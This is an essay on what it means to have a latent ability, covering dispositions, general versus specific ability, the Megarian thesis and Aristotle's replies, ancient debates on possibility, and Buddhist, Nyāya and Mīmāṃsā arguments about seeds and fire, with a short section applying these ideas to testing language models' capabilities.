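# What it means for a system to have a latent ability

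## The parts of an ability claim

A latent ability is an ability that something has but is not showing. People credit a sleeping pianist with the ability to play, a dry seed with the power to sprout and a glass on a shelf with fragility. More recently, they have credited AI models with skills that no user has yet seen. Philosophers since Aristotle have discussed such claims in terms of powers, dispositions and abilities. Much of the dispute is about whether an unused power is a real feature of its owner or only a way of talking about what would happen in other circumstances. People who test AI systems face a practical version of this question, because a model that fails a task may succeed when given clearer instructions.

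The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a well-trained tennis player who is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball, with nothing preventing her from serving. Another player might have the same training but be miles from any court, with no racquet or ball. In one sense this second player can obviously serve, since she has trained for it and done it many times, but in another sense she obviously can't.

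The claim "she can serve" has several parts, and the two answers disagree about only some of them. The player is the bearer, the thing that has the ability. The serve is the manifestation, the event in which she exercises the ability. The racquet, ball and court are enabling conditions, which are necessary for a serve but don't produce one on their own. Her attempt is the trigger, which sets off the serve when the rest is in place. If a friend grips her serving arm, she won't serve, even though she has her racquet, her training and the intention to serve. Philosophers call this kind of obstacle a mask because it blocks the manifestation without changing the ability. The basis of the ability is the muscles, nerves and learned coordination that explain why she can serve and a beginner cannot.

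The literature often uses fewer parts. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) treats fragility as the glass's disposition, shattering as its manifestation and striking as the "circumstances of manifestation". The causal basis is whatever properties of the glass are causally responsible for the shattering. Hansson Wahlberg's *Causal Powers and Social Ontology* quotes the philosopher Rom Harré's formula for a power, which refers to "stimuli or conditions of an appropriate kind". Both phrasings can blur the distinction between the trigger and the enabling conditions. This matters little for a glass, which needs hardly anything except a blow to shatter, but it obscures why the tennis player might not serve. If she swings an empty hand, the trigger is present and the missing condition is a piece of equipment. She also won't serve if she has a racquet but doesn't want to play, because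 then the trigger is missing.

### Dispositions, abilities and tendencies

A disposition is a property that a thing has because of how it would tend to behave in certain circumstances. Fragility is the usual example, and a glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. It can be hard to say exactly which behaviour and which circumstances count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) discusses whether fragile things show their fragility only by shattering, or also by splintering or by collapsing as a house of cards does, and whether twisting and shaking count as well as striking. Philosophers therefore distinguish everyday words such as "fragile", which leave both matters open, from explicit descriptions such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". "Can serve" falls between the two, because it specifies the event but does not specify the circumstances.

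An ability is a power to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the term more narrowly, as a power that relates an agent to an action. By that definition, speaking French is an ability but understanding French is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically an action. The narrower definition suits debates about free will but fits AI poorly, because researchers discuss what models are capable of without having settled whether a model is an agent. The broader sense, in which "ability" and "capability" mean the same thing, assumes less about that question.

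Abilities also differ from tendencies. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) describes a habitual smoker as a man prone to smoke whenever he is not eating, sleeping, lecturing or attending a funeral. If he went ten years without lighting his pipe, in good conditions for smoking, he would not be a habitual smoker. But if a player who can serve underarm goes ten years without doing so, it follows only that she prefers not to. Not doing something is therefore direct evidence against a tendency to do it, but only weak evidence against the ability unless someone shows that the person tried.

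Ryle also notes that the same success can come about in different ways. Two boys give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket, the other by working it out. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, we can't tell from that shot alone whether he was lucky. If he has the skill, he will get on or near the bull's eye again when the wind strengthens, the range changes and the target moves. An ability claim therefore covers cases beyond the one observed, so a single performance, good or bad, is weak evidence for or against it.

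### General and specific ability

Philosophers would say that the player without a racquet has the general ability to serve, which a person keeps when the means or the opportunity is missing. She lacks the specific ability, which is to be in a position to act here and now, with every requirement met. Simon Kittle's *On General and Non-General Abilities* (2022) uses an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who is able to golf but not just now, because he is in his office, which is too small for a golf course. Kittle points out that if being unable to golf now meant that Mele had no ability to golf at all, there would be no way to tell a golfer without a course from a man who had never learned.

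The word "can" has more uses than this pair covers. J. L. Austin, whom Kittle follows here, noticed that it sometimes ascribes an ability, sometimes only an opportunity, and sometimes both. A British citizen is able to apply for a British passport even if he could never fill in the form correctly, but only in the sense that he has the opportunity. *The Concept of Mind* has a longer list of uses, mostly about swimming. A fish lying inert in the mud can swim, because it is not disabled. John Doe can swim, because he has learned and not forgotten. A woman can swim now that her doctor has withdrawn his veto. Richard Roe can swim if he is willing to learn. Roe's case needs particular care in any discussion of latent ability, because he does not yet have the ability to swim in the general or the specific sense. He has the ability to acquire it, which is easy to confuse with the ability John Doe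 already has.

It is also an open question whether general or specific abilities are more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proposals. On the first, a specific ability is a general ability plus something further, such as an opportunity, so a player has the general ability to serve and only sometimes gets to use it. On the second, having a general ability means having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances, so the player's general ability consists in being able to serve on those occasions.

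### Writing the conditions into the claim

If the trouble with "she can serve" is that it leaves the circumstances unsaid, the obvious remedy is to say them. The full form of the claim is then:

*x can do A, given conditions C.*

Here x is the bearer, A is the manifestation, and C is the set of circumstances to suppose, including the absence of obstacles. To check the claim, suppose that C holds and that the trigger comes, and ask whether A follows often enough. (How often is enough depends on the ability. People expect near-perfect success at walking and much less at scoring penalties.)

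The form comes from Kittle, who calls C the "definitional circumstances" of an ability and argues for them with an invented case. Marvin can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to one particular song. He has built every beat of that song into an imaginary building where he places the cards. Mary can do it while listening to any heavy metal track, Marty to any classical piece, and Margot to any music. None of them can do it in silence. The four seem to have different abilities, which differ in C. The difference cannot be that only some of them have the opportunity, because the descriptions stay true of all four when no music is playing.

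Marvin also shows how the verdict can change while the bearer does not. He can memorise the pack given the song but not given silence. Both are true of him at the same moment, so switching the music off changes what he is in a position to do without changing anything in him. The same notation expresses both the general and specific senses of "can". He has the general ability if "given the song, Marvin can memorise the pack" is true, whether or not the song is on. He has the specific ability if that sentence is true and the song is on.

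Fixing a normal C for each kind of action may not avoid these problems. Kittle argues that if anything counts as normal for memorising cards, it is probably near-silence, since memory competitions usually take place that way, and by that standard none of the four can do it at all. A result under one C also doesn't automatically carry over to another. If Dina can drive on narrow, icy roads in high winds, she can presumably drive on easier ones. But if Dan, a nervous learner, can drive on wide, straight, empty roads in good weather, we can't infer from this whether he can drive in traffic.

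Free choice of C has an awkward consequence, which a referee pressed on Kittle. Almost anyone who has played a little tennis can beat a multiple grand slam champion, given that she is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. Kittle accepts this. The claim is true of a mediocre player and false of someone who has never held a racquet, so it marks a difference between people, though the ability is different from being able to beat a healthy champion. This seems right, but it puts a burden on anyone who claims that x can do A, because with enough help written into C, the claim is true but we learn very little about x from it.

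### Whether the ability is anything more

Writing out C makes the central question more precise. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, asks whether dispositions are real properties in their own right or are somehow derived from other elements. Suppose we list everything the tennis player needs in order to serve: a racquet, a ball, a court, a sound shoulder, years of practice, an attempt, and no friend holding her arm. The question is then whether her ability is something further or is already covered by the list.

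On the reductive view, an ability is nothing over and above the conditions under which the event becomes possible, and "she can serve" is a short way of saying that a serve becomes possible when those conditions are met. Ryle is the best-known forerunner of this view. For him, to call glass brittle is to say that it would fly into fragments if struck, and having such a property "is not to be in a particular state". He calls statements about abilities inference-tickets. Someone who knows that John Doe reads French may infer, from his having read a telegram, that he made sense of it. *The Concept of Mind* argues against looking for something hidden that justifies such inferences. The only grounds for believing in the hidden item are the predictions it is supposed to justify, and the step from those predictions to the hidden item would itself need justifying.

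The realist view holds that an ability is a further, real property of its bearer, present whether or not it is ever exercised. Hansson Wahlberg, in criticising how social scientists use the notion of powers, sets out two marks by which philosophers generally recognise them. First, a power is intrinsic, meaning that its bearer does not have it by standing in relations to outside things. Second, what a power enables its bearer to do is essential to it, so a property that enabled something else would be a different property. He tests the first mark with duplicates. An exact copy of a police officer, alone on a remote planet, could not arrest anyone in the relevant sense, because the authority to arrest depends on a surrounding society. On this account, the officer's ability to arrest was never a power in the strict sense, although "she can arrest you" was true. A copy of the tennis player would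 presumably keep whatever it is in her that makes her a server, even with no racquet nearby.

Suppose a tennis player and a beginner are on a train, and neither has a racquet. They seem to differ even now, and I think cases like this draw most realists to their view. The reductive view can say that the two differ in what would happen if each had a racquet, but the realist asks what makes that true.

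A middle view answers that question by identifying the ability with part of the list, the bearer's own contribution to the larger set of conditions. David Lewis's 1997 account of dispositions has this structure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified statement, a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way when it has some intrinsic property that, if kept for long enough, would combine with the circumstances to cause the response. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* quotes his term for the joint cause, an "x-complete cause", which includes everything intrinsic to x that the effect needs but may leave out events elsewhere. On this view, a tennis player's contribution is the trained body, and the racquet and the court make up the rest of the conditions.

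This handles the two passengers well, but it also requires a line between the bearer and her surroundings, which is sometimes hard to draw. Kittle reproduces a conversation in which a doctor learns that a patient with crippled hands has written a note. "She's able to write?" he asks, shocked, and her husband explains that she works a very sensitive keyboard with a wand. The notation gives no way to decide whether the keyboard is part of C or part of the writer.

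### The same claim about a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. It writes by repeatedly choosing a fragment and adding it to the text. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions, that determine those probabilities. Developers set the weights by training, which adjusts them little by little so that the model predicts its training text better. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. A prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. Fine-tuning is a further round of training, usually much smaller, that changes the existing weights. A harness is the software around the model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools and acts on its outputs, for instance by running code the model has written. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the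 answers.

In the notation, x is the model with its weights, and A might be solving a given kind of problem. C includes the wording of the prompt, the method of choosing fragments, the tools and the time allowed. Rewording a prompt changes C but not x, as switching on the music did for Marvin. Fine-tuning changes x, so it raises the same doubt as in Richard Roe's case about whether the model already had the ability or has just learned it. The harness plays the role that the patient's keyboard did. Unlike in tennis, the question that triggers an answer and the instructions that make a good answer possible usually reach the model in the same piece of text, so a tester can easily mistake a missing condition for a failed trigger.

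Suppose a developer runs a benchmark to find out whether a model could help someone break into a computer network, and the model never succeeds. The result shows only that x did not do A under the C of that test. The model may lack the ability, or a condition may be missing, in which case the model is like Margot at a memory competition. The developer can vary C and try again. This is part of what AI researchers call elicitation, which means changing prompts, tools or training so that a model shows an ability they think it already has. A success would then suggest that a condition had been missing, provided the new C did not itself produce the outcome, as the anaesthetic did for the tennis champion. Further failures would make a missing ability more likely, by an amount that depends on how many of the relevant conditions the developer has tried. On the reductive view, a complete table of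 conditions and outcomes would contain everything there is to know about the ability. A realist would treat the same table as evidence about something in the model that was there before the first test.

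## Whether an ability exists while it is not being used

Saying that a sleeping pianist can play assumes that an ability can exist while it is not being used. The Megarians, a group of Greek philosophers in the fourth century BC, rejected that assumption. According to Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, they held that a thing can act only while it is acting. On their view, a man can build while he is laying bricks but loses that ability when he puts down his trowel.

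The Megarians were a loose circle that began with Euclid of Megara (not the geometer), a companion of Socrates. Chame (2022), in *On the Megarians of Metaphysics IX 3*, describes their taste for arguments that exploit ambiguous words. He thinks the thesis probably came from Eubulides, whom ancient writers credit with the Liar paradox, or from someone close to him.

### Why anyone would believe it

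Aristotle doesn't give the Megarians' reasons. *Aristóteles e a tradição megárica acerca da dynamis* (Saar, 2023) reviews several attempts to supply them. Thomas Aquinas supposed that the Megarians thought everything happens by necessity, so whatever does not happen was never possible. The modern scholar Jonathan Beere starts instead from how hard it is to say when a sentence containing "can" is true.

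Saar gives the example of a lawn that has dried out in hot weather but doesn't catch fire when someone holds a lighter to it. A Megarian will say that something the lawn needed in order to burn must have been missing, because otherwise it would have burned. On this view, the lawn could not have burned in its actual circumstances, and the same reasoning applies to everything that fails to happen.

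In the notation *x can do A, given C*, the Megarian includes in C everything that is true at the time, including whether the trigger has occurred, so x can do A exactly when x does A. This is stricter than specific ability as philosophers usually understand it. A tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve even if she hasn't decided to, but the Megarian also requires the decision, so on that view she cannot yet serve.

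The Megarian's only evidence that the lawn lacked something is that it did not burn. If some events happen by chance, the grass might not catch fire even with every condition in place, so the Megarian has to assume that complete conditions always produce their result. Many people would grant that assumption for grass, but it is harder to grant for a penalty kick.

### The builder, the perceiver and the man in the chair

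Aristotle lists what he considers obvious absurdities in the view, beginning with skills. People acquire the art of building only by learning it, and lose it only through forgetting, accident or the passage of time. On the Megarian view, a builder loses his art whenever he stops building. When he resumes, he builds as well as before, so he must have regained the art without being taught again. In *Aristotle, Heidegger, and the Megarians*, Unlu (2020) takes the core of the objection to be that the Megarians confuse ceasing to use an art with losing it.

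A Megarian could reply that the builder keeps his training while he is idle and loses only the ability. Training is then one of several requirements for building, along with bricks, daylight and a decision to start. The builder needs no new lessons when he resumes because he never lost his training. This reply is consistent, but it requires the Megarian to concede that the idle builder differs from a man who never learned, that this difference came from learning and could be lost through forgetting, and that it helps explain how the builder can start again. The two sides then disagree mostly about what to call an "ability".

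The Megarian could deny that anything in the builder lasts, but then he could no longer use abilities to explain what things do. Friend (2021), in *Megarian Variable Actualism*, reports an objection of this kind from the philosopher George Molnar. People explain why vases break by saying that vases, unlike anvils, are fragile. If a vase were fragile only while it was breaking, its fragility would depend on the breaking and could not explain it.

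Aristotle next raises two objections about perception. The first is that if a thing has its powers only while exercising them, nothing is hot, cold or sweet unless someone is perceiving it. He regards this as a return to the view of the sophist Protagoras that things are as they seem to each person. A Megarian could accept the conclusion about sweetness. Many people think that sugar in a closed jar has a chemical structure but no taste, and that view involves no contradiction. The conclusion is harder to accept for heat, since a fire in an empty house goes on warming the walls.

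Aristotle's other objection is that if people have sight only while they are seeing, they go blind many times a day. He calls a creature blind if it would naturally have sight but lacks it, at a time when it would naturally have it. The Megarian's best answer is to change the definition and call someone blind only if he would see nothing even with his eyes open in good light. This separates blind people from people who are blinking. But "would see with his eyes open in good light" is very close to what everyone else means by having sight, so this answer brings back the unused ability that the Megarian denies.

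Aristotle's last and most ambitious objection is that the Megarians' view rules out all change. If what is not happening cannot happen, then a man who is sitting cannot get up. He will sit forever, and anyone who says that he will get up is saying something false.

This objection is the easiest to answer because, as Shaikh points out in *Aristotle's Theory of Powers* (2019), the Megarian only has to attach times to his claims. That a man sitting at noon cannot be standing at noon does not imply that he cannot stand a minute later, and if he is standing then, he can stand then. The Greek word *adunaton* means both "incapable" and "impossible", and Chame argues that Aristotle, who knew the difference, deliberately conflates the two senses here. Aristotle's conclusion follows only if lacking a capacity now makes the action impossible later, which a Megarian need not accept. Saar adds, following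 Beere, that the Megarian thesis is compatible with a world in which everything changes all the time.

Shaikh finds a deeper thought behind the objection. For Aristotle, standing up takes time, and a power must exist beforehand to bring the man from sitting to standing. Shaikh worries that this comes close to assuming what Aristotle set out to prove. A Megarian could also say that a man halfway out of his chair is already exercising his power to rise, and so has it by Megarian standards. But he can't say that the power existed a moment earlier and helped start the movement.

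Friend still defends the thesis, at least for powers that scientists measure. One example is the stiffness of a spring, which relates the load to how far the spring stretches. A spring with a stiffness of 600 newtons per metre stretches by one centimetre under a load of six newtons, and does not stretch under no load. Friend argues that the stiffness is directed at the whole range of possible extensions, including zero, so the spring is manifesting it all the time. This works well for springs, but it is hard to see how it could defend the original thesis about builders, because a sleeping builder would have to count as building at a rate of zero.

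### Writing the conditions into the capacity

After the objections, Aristotle offers a test. A thing is capable of something if nothing impossible would follow from its doing it. Shaikh notes that the result depends on what we hold fixed while we imagine the thing done. If we hold every present fact fixed, a sitting man's standing contradicts the fact that he is sitting, so the test supports the Megarian view that he cannot stand. If we hold nothing fixed, anything that is not impossible in itself passes. Aristotle needs to hold some facts fixed but not all, and two chapters later he says more about what a capacity includes.

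Aristotle writes that a capacity is a capacity for something, at some time and in some way, with whatever other qualifications belong in its definition. He then distinguishes two kinds. A capacity without reason, such as fire's capacity to heat, produces one sort of effect. When the fire and something it can heat come together in the right way, the fire must act and the other thing must be acted on. A capacity that involves reason can produce contrary effects, as a doctor's knowledge can be used to cure or to harm. It can't produce both at once, so Aristotle says that desire or will must determine which one occurs. Once the desire is settled and the circumstances are right, the doctor too must act.

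Aristotle says that he need not add "if nothing external prevents it", because the positive conditions already rule out hindrances. Shaikh spells this out for burning. Strictly speaking, the power to burn is a power to burn in the presence of oxygen, out of the ocean, and so on for anything else that might interfere. Each added condition removes another way the fire could fail, and when none is left, the burning necessarily follows.

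Aristotle includes the conditions for using an ability (C in the notation) in the definition of the ability itself. A builder's ability is the ability to build when he has bricks and wants to build. He still has it when he is idle in bed, because the bricks and the wish are needed for him to use the ability, not to have it.

One sentence in the chapter seems to conflict with Aristotle's argument against the Megarians. He writes that a thing has the potency in question when the object to be acted on is present and in a certain state. If that means a builder has no capacity until the bricks arrive, Aristotle has conceded much of his argument. Shaikh reads the closely related opening lines of the chapter differently and finds no suggestion there that agent and object become capable only when they meet. His reading fits the earlier argument about lunch better. It also separates the question of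 what an ability is an ability to do from the question of when somebody has it, which the Megarians confused.

### Wood at the bottom of the sea

Later philosophers put the question in terms of what is possible, and they tested their answers by asking whether a piece of wood lying on the seabed can burn.

Diodorus Cronus, whom historians usually count among the later Megarians, held that the possible is what either is or will be true. He supported this with what ancient writers called the Master Argument. Chame gives the three claims that, according to the Stoic teacher Epictetus, cannot all be true together:

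- Every truth about the past is necessary.
- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

Diodorus kept the first two and gave up the last. Nobody knows exactly how he derived the contradiction, since Epictetus doesn't explain it and the original is lost. The resulting definition is milder than the thesis Aristotle attacked, because it allows that a sitting man can stand, as long as he will stand at some later time.

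Philo of Megara, a pupil of Diodorus, held that whether something is possible depends only on the subject's fitness for it, even when circumstances prevent it from happening. On his view, a log on the seabed can burn because wood is the sort of thing that burns, even though the log never will and the water would prevent it. The Stoics kept Philo's requirement of fitness and added a second condition. In the version given by the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, a proposition is possible if it admits of being true and nothing external prevents it from being true.

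An example with three logs makes the differences clearer. One lies on the seabed until it rots. Another lies beside it, but next year a diver will bring it up, and someone will dry it and burn it. A third is dry on the beach, and nobody will ever light it. Philo says all three can burn. Diodorus has to say that only the log the diver will bring up can burn, and that it can already burn while it is under water. On the Stoic definition, "this log is burning" is impossible for both submerged logs as long as the sea covers them, and possible for the one on the beach.

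Diodorus's answer is a poor guide to the log itself, because the two submerged logs may be exact duplicates, with the only difference being what a diver will do next year. By the duplicate test that Hansson Wahlberg applied to the police officer, Diodorus's possibility cannot be a power of the log. Philo's possibility passes that test because it depends only on the wood, but a log can have it even on the seabed, where it cannot burn. In the terms used for the tennis player, Philo describes something like a general ability and the Stoics something closer to a specific one.

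The Stoic condition also needs a boundary between what is external and what belongs to the subject. Suppose the diver has just laid his log on the beach, and it won't light because its fibres are full of water. If that water is external, it is still preventing the log from burning, but if it is now part of the log, the log itself has become unfit to burn. The definition is also unclear about things that are absent. A dry log sealed in a jar without air can't burn, even though nothing is in its way.

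### The seed in the granary

Indian philosophers argued about the same question using a seed. Buddhists in the tradition of the philosophers Dignāga and Dharmakīrti held that nothing lasts longer than a moment, and one of their proofs starts from the fact that grain does not sprout in storage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ratnakīrti* describes the version of an eleventh-century scholar at the monastery of Vikramaśīla, who condensed the longer works of his teacher Jñānaśrīmitra. For Ratnakīrti, to exist is to be able to produce an effect. One can set out the argument as follows:

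1. What a thing is able to produce is part of what makes it the thing it is.
2. Whatever is able to produce a sprout produces one.
3. The seed in the granary does not produce a sprout.
4. So the seed in the granary is not able to produce a sprout.
5. The seed in the wet soil produces a sprout, so it is able to.
6. So the seed in the granary and the seed in the soil are different things.

According to Ratnakīrti, the seed a farmer sows is not the one he stored, though the farmer thinks it is. There was a series of seeds, each lasting for the shortest possible time and giving rise to the next, and only the last produced a sprout. Ratnakīrti argues that if the seed were the same thing at any two moments, whether or not it was moved from granary to field between them, it would have the same effect at both, and he holds that we never observe this.

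Step 2 is the Megarian thesis applied to seeds. The Megarians could say that a builder remains the same man as he gains and loses his ability, but step 1 rules this out, so Ratnakīrti has to conclude that the seed itself has been replaced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he assumes that we can know of an ability only by observing its effect. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that the stored seed is unable to sprout, only that we don't know whether it is able to.

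The philosophers of the Nyāya school, who believed that things persist through time, rejected step 2. Both sides could agree that the seed is the main cause of the sprout and that soil and water are auxiliary causes. According to Nyāya, the seed's capacity is its nature of producing a sprout when the auxiliary causes are present. The stored seed already has that nature and lacks only the auxiliary causes. It is no more contradictory for a seed to sprout with water but not without it than for Marvin to be able to memorise a pack of cards with his song but not in silence.

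Udayana, the best known of the Nyāya philosophers who answered Ratnakīrti and his teacher, asked what "able" means in the argument. If it means "actually producing", step 2 is trivially true, and step 4 only means that the stored seed is not sprouting, which nobody had denied. If it means "fit to produce", step 2 is false, because a fit seed may lack water and so not sprout.

No Buddhist replied to Udayana. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes this to the dissolution of Buddhist institutions in India after the eleventh century and doubts that he had persuaded anyone. But Buddhists had already answered the appeal to auxiliary causes, such as water and soil, in earlier exchanges. They argued that if water and soil change the seed, the capacity to sprout belongs to the changed seed, and the stored one never had it. If they don't change the seed, it gained nothing from them and should have sprouted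 in the granary.

Causes can contribute to a joint effect without changing one another, so the claim that unchanged things gain nothing from their helpers is too hasty. Shaikh discusses Aristotle's example of a team of men hauling a ship that none of them could move alone. The others don't make any one hauler stronger, but he can't move the ship until they come. Nyāya philosophers said much the same of the seed and its auxiliaries, which produce the sprout together.

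The Buddhists have a stronger case when they say that the seed changes, since a real seed takes up water and swells before it sprouts. But the swollen seed can still be the same seed. To conclude that it is a new thing, one must already accept a very strict form of step 1, in which any difference in what a thing can produce makes it a different thing. We can conclude only that some conditions change the thing that has the ability and others don't. A racquet doesn't change the tennis player, but water may give the seed an ability that it previously had only the ability to acquire. The dry seed would then be more like Richard Roe before his swimming lessons than like John Doe after them. Obstacles raise a further problem, which Indian philosophers discussed using the example of a fire that stops burning things when a certain gem is near.

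Most of these philosophers did not discuss all three cases in the table, so some of the verdicts are inferred from their positions.

| Position | Idle builder | Stored seed | Submerged wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megarians | Cannot build until he is building | Cannot sprout until it is sprouting | Cannot burn |
| Aristotle | Can build, given materials and the wish to | Can sprout, given soil and water | Can burn, given air and no water |
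| Diodorus | Can build if he ever will again | Can sprout if it ever will | Can burn only if it one day will |
| Philo | Can build | Can sprout | Can burn, even where it lies |
| Stoics | Can build unless something outside him prevents it | Unclear: it lacks water, but nothing blocks it | Cannot burn while the sea covers it |
| Ratnakīrti | Cannot build; the man who resumes work is a different thing | Cannot sprout; the seed that sprouts is a different thing | Cannot burn; any log that burns later is a different thing |
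| Udayana and Nyāya | Can build when the other causes are present | Can sprout when the other causes are present | Can burn when the other causes are present |

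## A power that is lost and restored: the Indian debate on fire and the gem

The seed in the granary had never sprouted, but Indian philosophers also argued about something that seems to have a power, lose it and get it back. A fire is burning whatever it touches. Someone puts a moonstone beside it, and the flames look the same, but a cloth held in them doesn't catch. Someone else then adds a sunstone, leaving the moonstone in place, and the fire burns cloth again. Some versions use a spell instead of the moonstone. Both sides assumed that fire behaves like this around such gems. A reader who doubts it can treat the story as a thought experiment, because the dispute is about what would follow from it.

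### The Mīmāṃsā argument for a power

Philosophers of the Mīmāṃsā school, which specialised in interpreting the Vedas and their rituals, used the case to argue that a fire has a power (*śakti*) distinct from the fire itself. Bhadra (2014), in *Nyayakusumanjali of Udayana (study)*, reports their reasoning, which one can set out in steps:

1. The fire burns cloth, stops burning it when the moonstone arrives, and burns it again when the sunstone arrives.
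2. The fire is present the whole time.
3. If the fire by itself were the cause of burning, it would burn cloth the whole time.
4. So the cause must be the fire with some further feature, which the moonstone destroys and the sunstone produces again.
5. That feature is the fire's power to burn.

Members of the school, called Mīmāṃsakas, reasoned in the same way about ritual. In a sacrifice, priests may use only rice that someone has ritually sprinkled. The Mīmāṃsakas argued that sprinkled rice must therefore differ from unsprinkled rice, and concluded that sprinkling produces a power in the grain. They called this a derived power. The fire's power to burn is natural, because the causes that produce the fire produce its power along with it.

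Nobody claimed to have seen a power, and Kumārila, who founded one of the school's two branches in the seventh century, held that people know of powers by presumption (*arthāpatti*). This means accepting something unobserved because an observed fact would be inexplicable without it. Kamlashila and Jha, in *Tattva Sangraha Vol 2*, explain why he did not count this as inference. Inference requires already knowing that two things go together, as smoke does with fire, and nobody has such knowledge of a power and its effect. Shah, in *Indian Logic Part 01*, likens presumption to the way modern scientists form a hypothesis to explain their observations. If the comparison is right, the argument for the power is only as strong as the claim that nothing else explains the facts.

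The weak point is step 4. Even if the fire alone is not the whole cause of burning, it doesn't follow that whatever is missing beside the moonstone is missing from the fire. Someone looking across a valley at night sees a torch go out and come on again. One person may have taken out the battery and another put it back, or one person may have covered the lens with his hand and another pulled the hand away. The light disappears and returns in both cases, but the torch itself lost something only if the battery was removed.

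### The Nyāya reply

Jayanta, a ninth-century Nyāya philosopher from Kashmir, explained the case without appealing to a power. Shah reports that he held that a cause produces its effect when it has the right accessories, including the absence of anything that obstructs it, such as a spell. The fire beside the moonstone lacks one of these accessories, much as the stored seed lacks water.

This leaves the sunstone to explain. When the sunstone arrives, the fire burns cloth even though the moonstone is still there, so the absence of the moonstone can't be necessary for burning. Nyāya philosophers dealt with this by describing the obstructor more carefully. According to *A Critical Evaluation of the Opponents' Views and a Defense of Nyaya*, the real obstructor is not the moonstone as such but the moonstone in the absence of the sunstone. The condition for burning is then:

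*fire, and not (moonstone without sunstone)*

Given a fire and something to burn, there are four combinations of gems to check.

| Gems beside the fire | Moonstone without sunstone? | Does the fire burn cloth? | The power, according to Mīmāṃsā |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Present |
| Moonstone only | Yes | No | Destroyed |
| Moonstone and sunstone | No | Yes | Produced again |
| Sunstone only | No | Yes | Present |

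The story doesn't include a sunstone on its own. The condition implies that the fire would burn as usual in that case, which makes sense if the sunstone only counteracts the moonstone. The simpler condition "fire and no moonstone" wrongly implies that the fire won't burn when both gems are present, and "fire and a sunstone" would rule out every ordinary kitchen fire.

A Mīmāṃsaka also needs this condition, though it may look contrived because the Nyāya philosophers wrote it to fit the story. He has to say when the fire has its power, and he must answer that it has the power except when a moonstone is present without a sunstone. So he accepts the same condition and posits a power as well.

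Viswanatha Panchanana, in *Division of the Categories of the Nyáya Philosophy*, a Nyāya textbook with his own commentary, objects to the number of powers this requires. He says it is enough to count the gem's absence among the causes, and unreasonable to suppose endless powers, each with its own period of not yet existing and its own destruction. If someone moves a moonstone towards a fire and away again a hundred times, the Mīmāṃsaka must believe that the fire loses a hundred powers and gains a hundred new ones.

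Viswanatha also mentions that the fire burns again if someone takes the moonstone away, so on the Mīmāṃsā view the fire must also gain a power when the gem is removed. It is hard to see what produces this power, because the only change near the fire is that the moonstone is gone. A Mīmāṃsaka could say that the fire keeps renewing its power as long as nothing stops it, but that condition is the absence of an obstructor, which he had hoped to do without.

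### Whether an absence can be a cause

The Mīmāṃsakas' main objection to the Nyāya reply was that an absence can't cause anything. Clay and a potter produce a pot, and both exist. A moonstone that isn't there seems unable to help a fire burn. Bhadra reports the objection as a generalisation from experience that every effect has a positive cause.

One Nyāya answer is that absences can at least be effects. Smashing a pot results in its absence, and if an absence can be an effect, there seems to be no reason why it can't be a cause. An opponent may reply that the effect of smashing a pot is a heap of shards. *Indian Logic Part 01* describes a similar exchange between Jayanta and a Buddhist. The Buddhist said that when a jar ceases to exist, all that happens is that the jar is not there. Jayanta answered that to say the jar is not there is to say that its absence is there. This answer assumes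 that "not" stands for something in the world, which the Buddhist had just denied.

Udayana had a better answer. According to Bhadra, he held that something is a cause if the effect occurs when it is present along with the other causes, and does not occur when it is absent. It need not perform any further function or produce any special property. The absence of an unopposed moonstone passes this test, just as the fire does.

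On its own, though, the test counts too many things as causes. A potter's father, for example, invariably precedes the pot. Viswanatha therefore defines a cause as something that invariably precedes the effect and is not superfluous. His examples of superfluous items include the potter's father, the colour of the stick that turns the wheel and the donkey that carried the clay. The potter would make the pot just as well if the clay had come by cart. The absence of an unopposed moonstone is not superfluous, because putting a moonstone beside the fire stops the burning even when everything else is in place. The power, however, seems superfluous, at least if the fire and the gems already account for every case. The Mīmāṃsaka would disagree, since he thinks the fire makes a difference only because of its power.

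How far an opponent can press the objection depends on whether he believes that absences exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gaṅgeśa* (2020), Nyāya philosophers counted absence among the basic kinds of thing, and a typical absence is the absence of something in particular from some place, such as a pot from a floor. The absence of a moonstone beside one fire is therefore different from its absence beside another. The two branches of Mīmāṃsā disagreed about whether absences exist. According to *Tattvabindu of Vachaspati Mishra (study)*, Kumārila's followers included absence but not power in their list of basic categories, while the followers of his pupil Prabhākara did the reverse. (Kumārila still believed in powers, but according to Keith's *Karma Mimansa*, he counted them among the qualities of things.) Prabhākara's followers could therefore say that absences cause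 nothing because there are none. Kumārila's followers accepted absences, so they had to argue that absences never produce anything.

The Nyāya reply can still work even if the objection succeeds and only positive things are causes. One can say, without mentioning a power, that fire burns cloth unless something prevents it, and that an unopposed moonstone prevents it. The absence of an unopposed moonstone is then an enabling condition but not a cause.

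### Whether the power is permanent or produced

Shah reports that Jayanta also argued that a power could be neither permanent nor temporary. If the power were permanent, the cause would keep producing its effect for ever. If it were temporary, something would have to produce it. On the Mīmāṃsā view, that thing would need a power to do so, which something would also have to produce, and so on without end.

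The argument against a permanent power is too quick, as Jayanta's own school should have recognised. A Mīmāṃsaka could say that a permanent power, like the stored seed's nature in the Nyāya account, has its effect only when the other causes are present. In this case, the cloth must be in the flames and there must be no unopposed moonstone nearby. But he would then have to give up the argument from the gem. A permanent power remains when the moonstone is nearby, so the burning can't stop because the power is lost.

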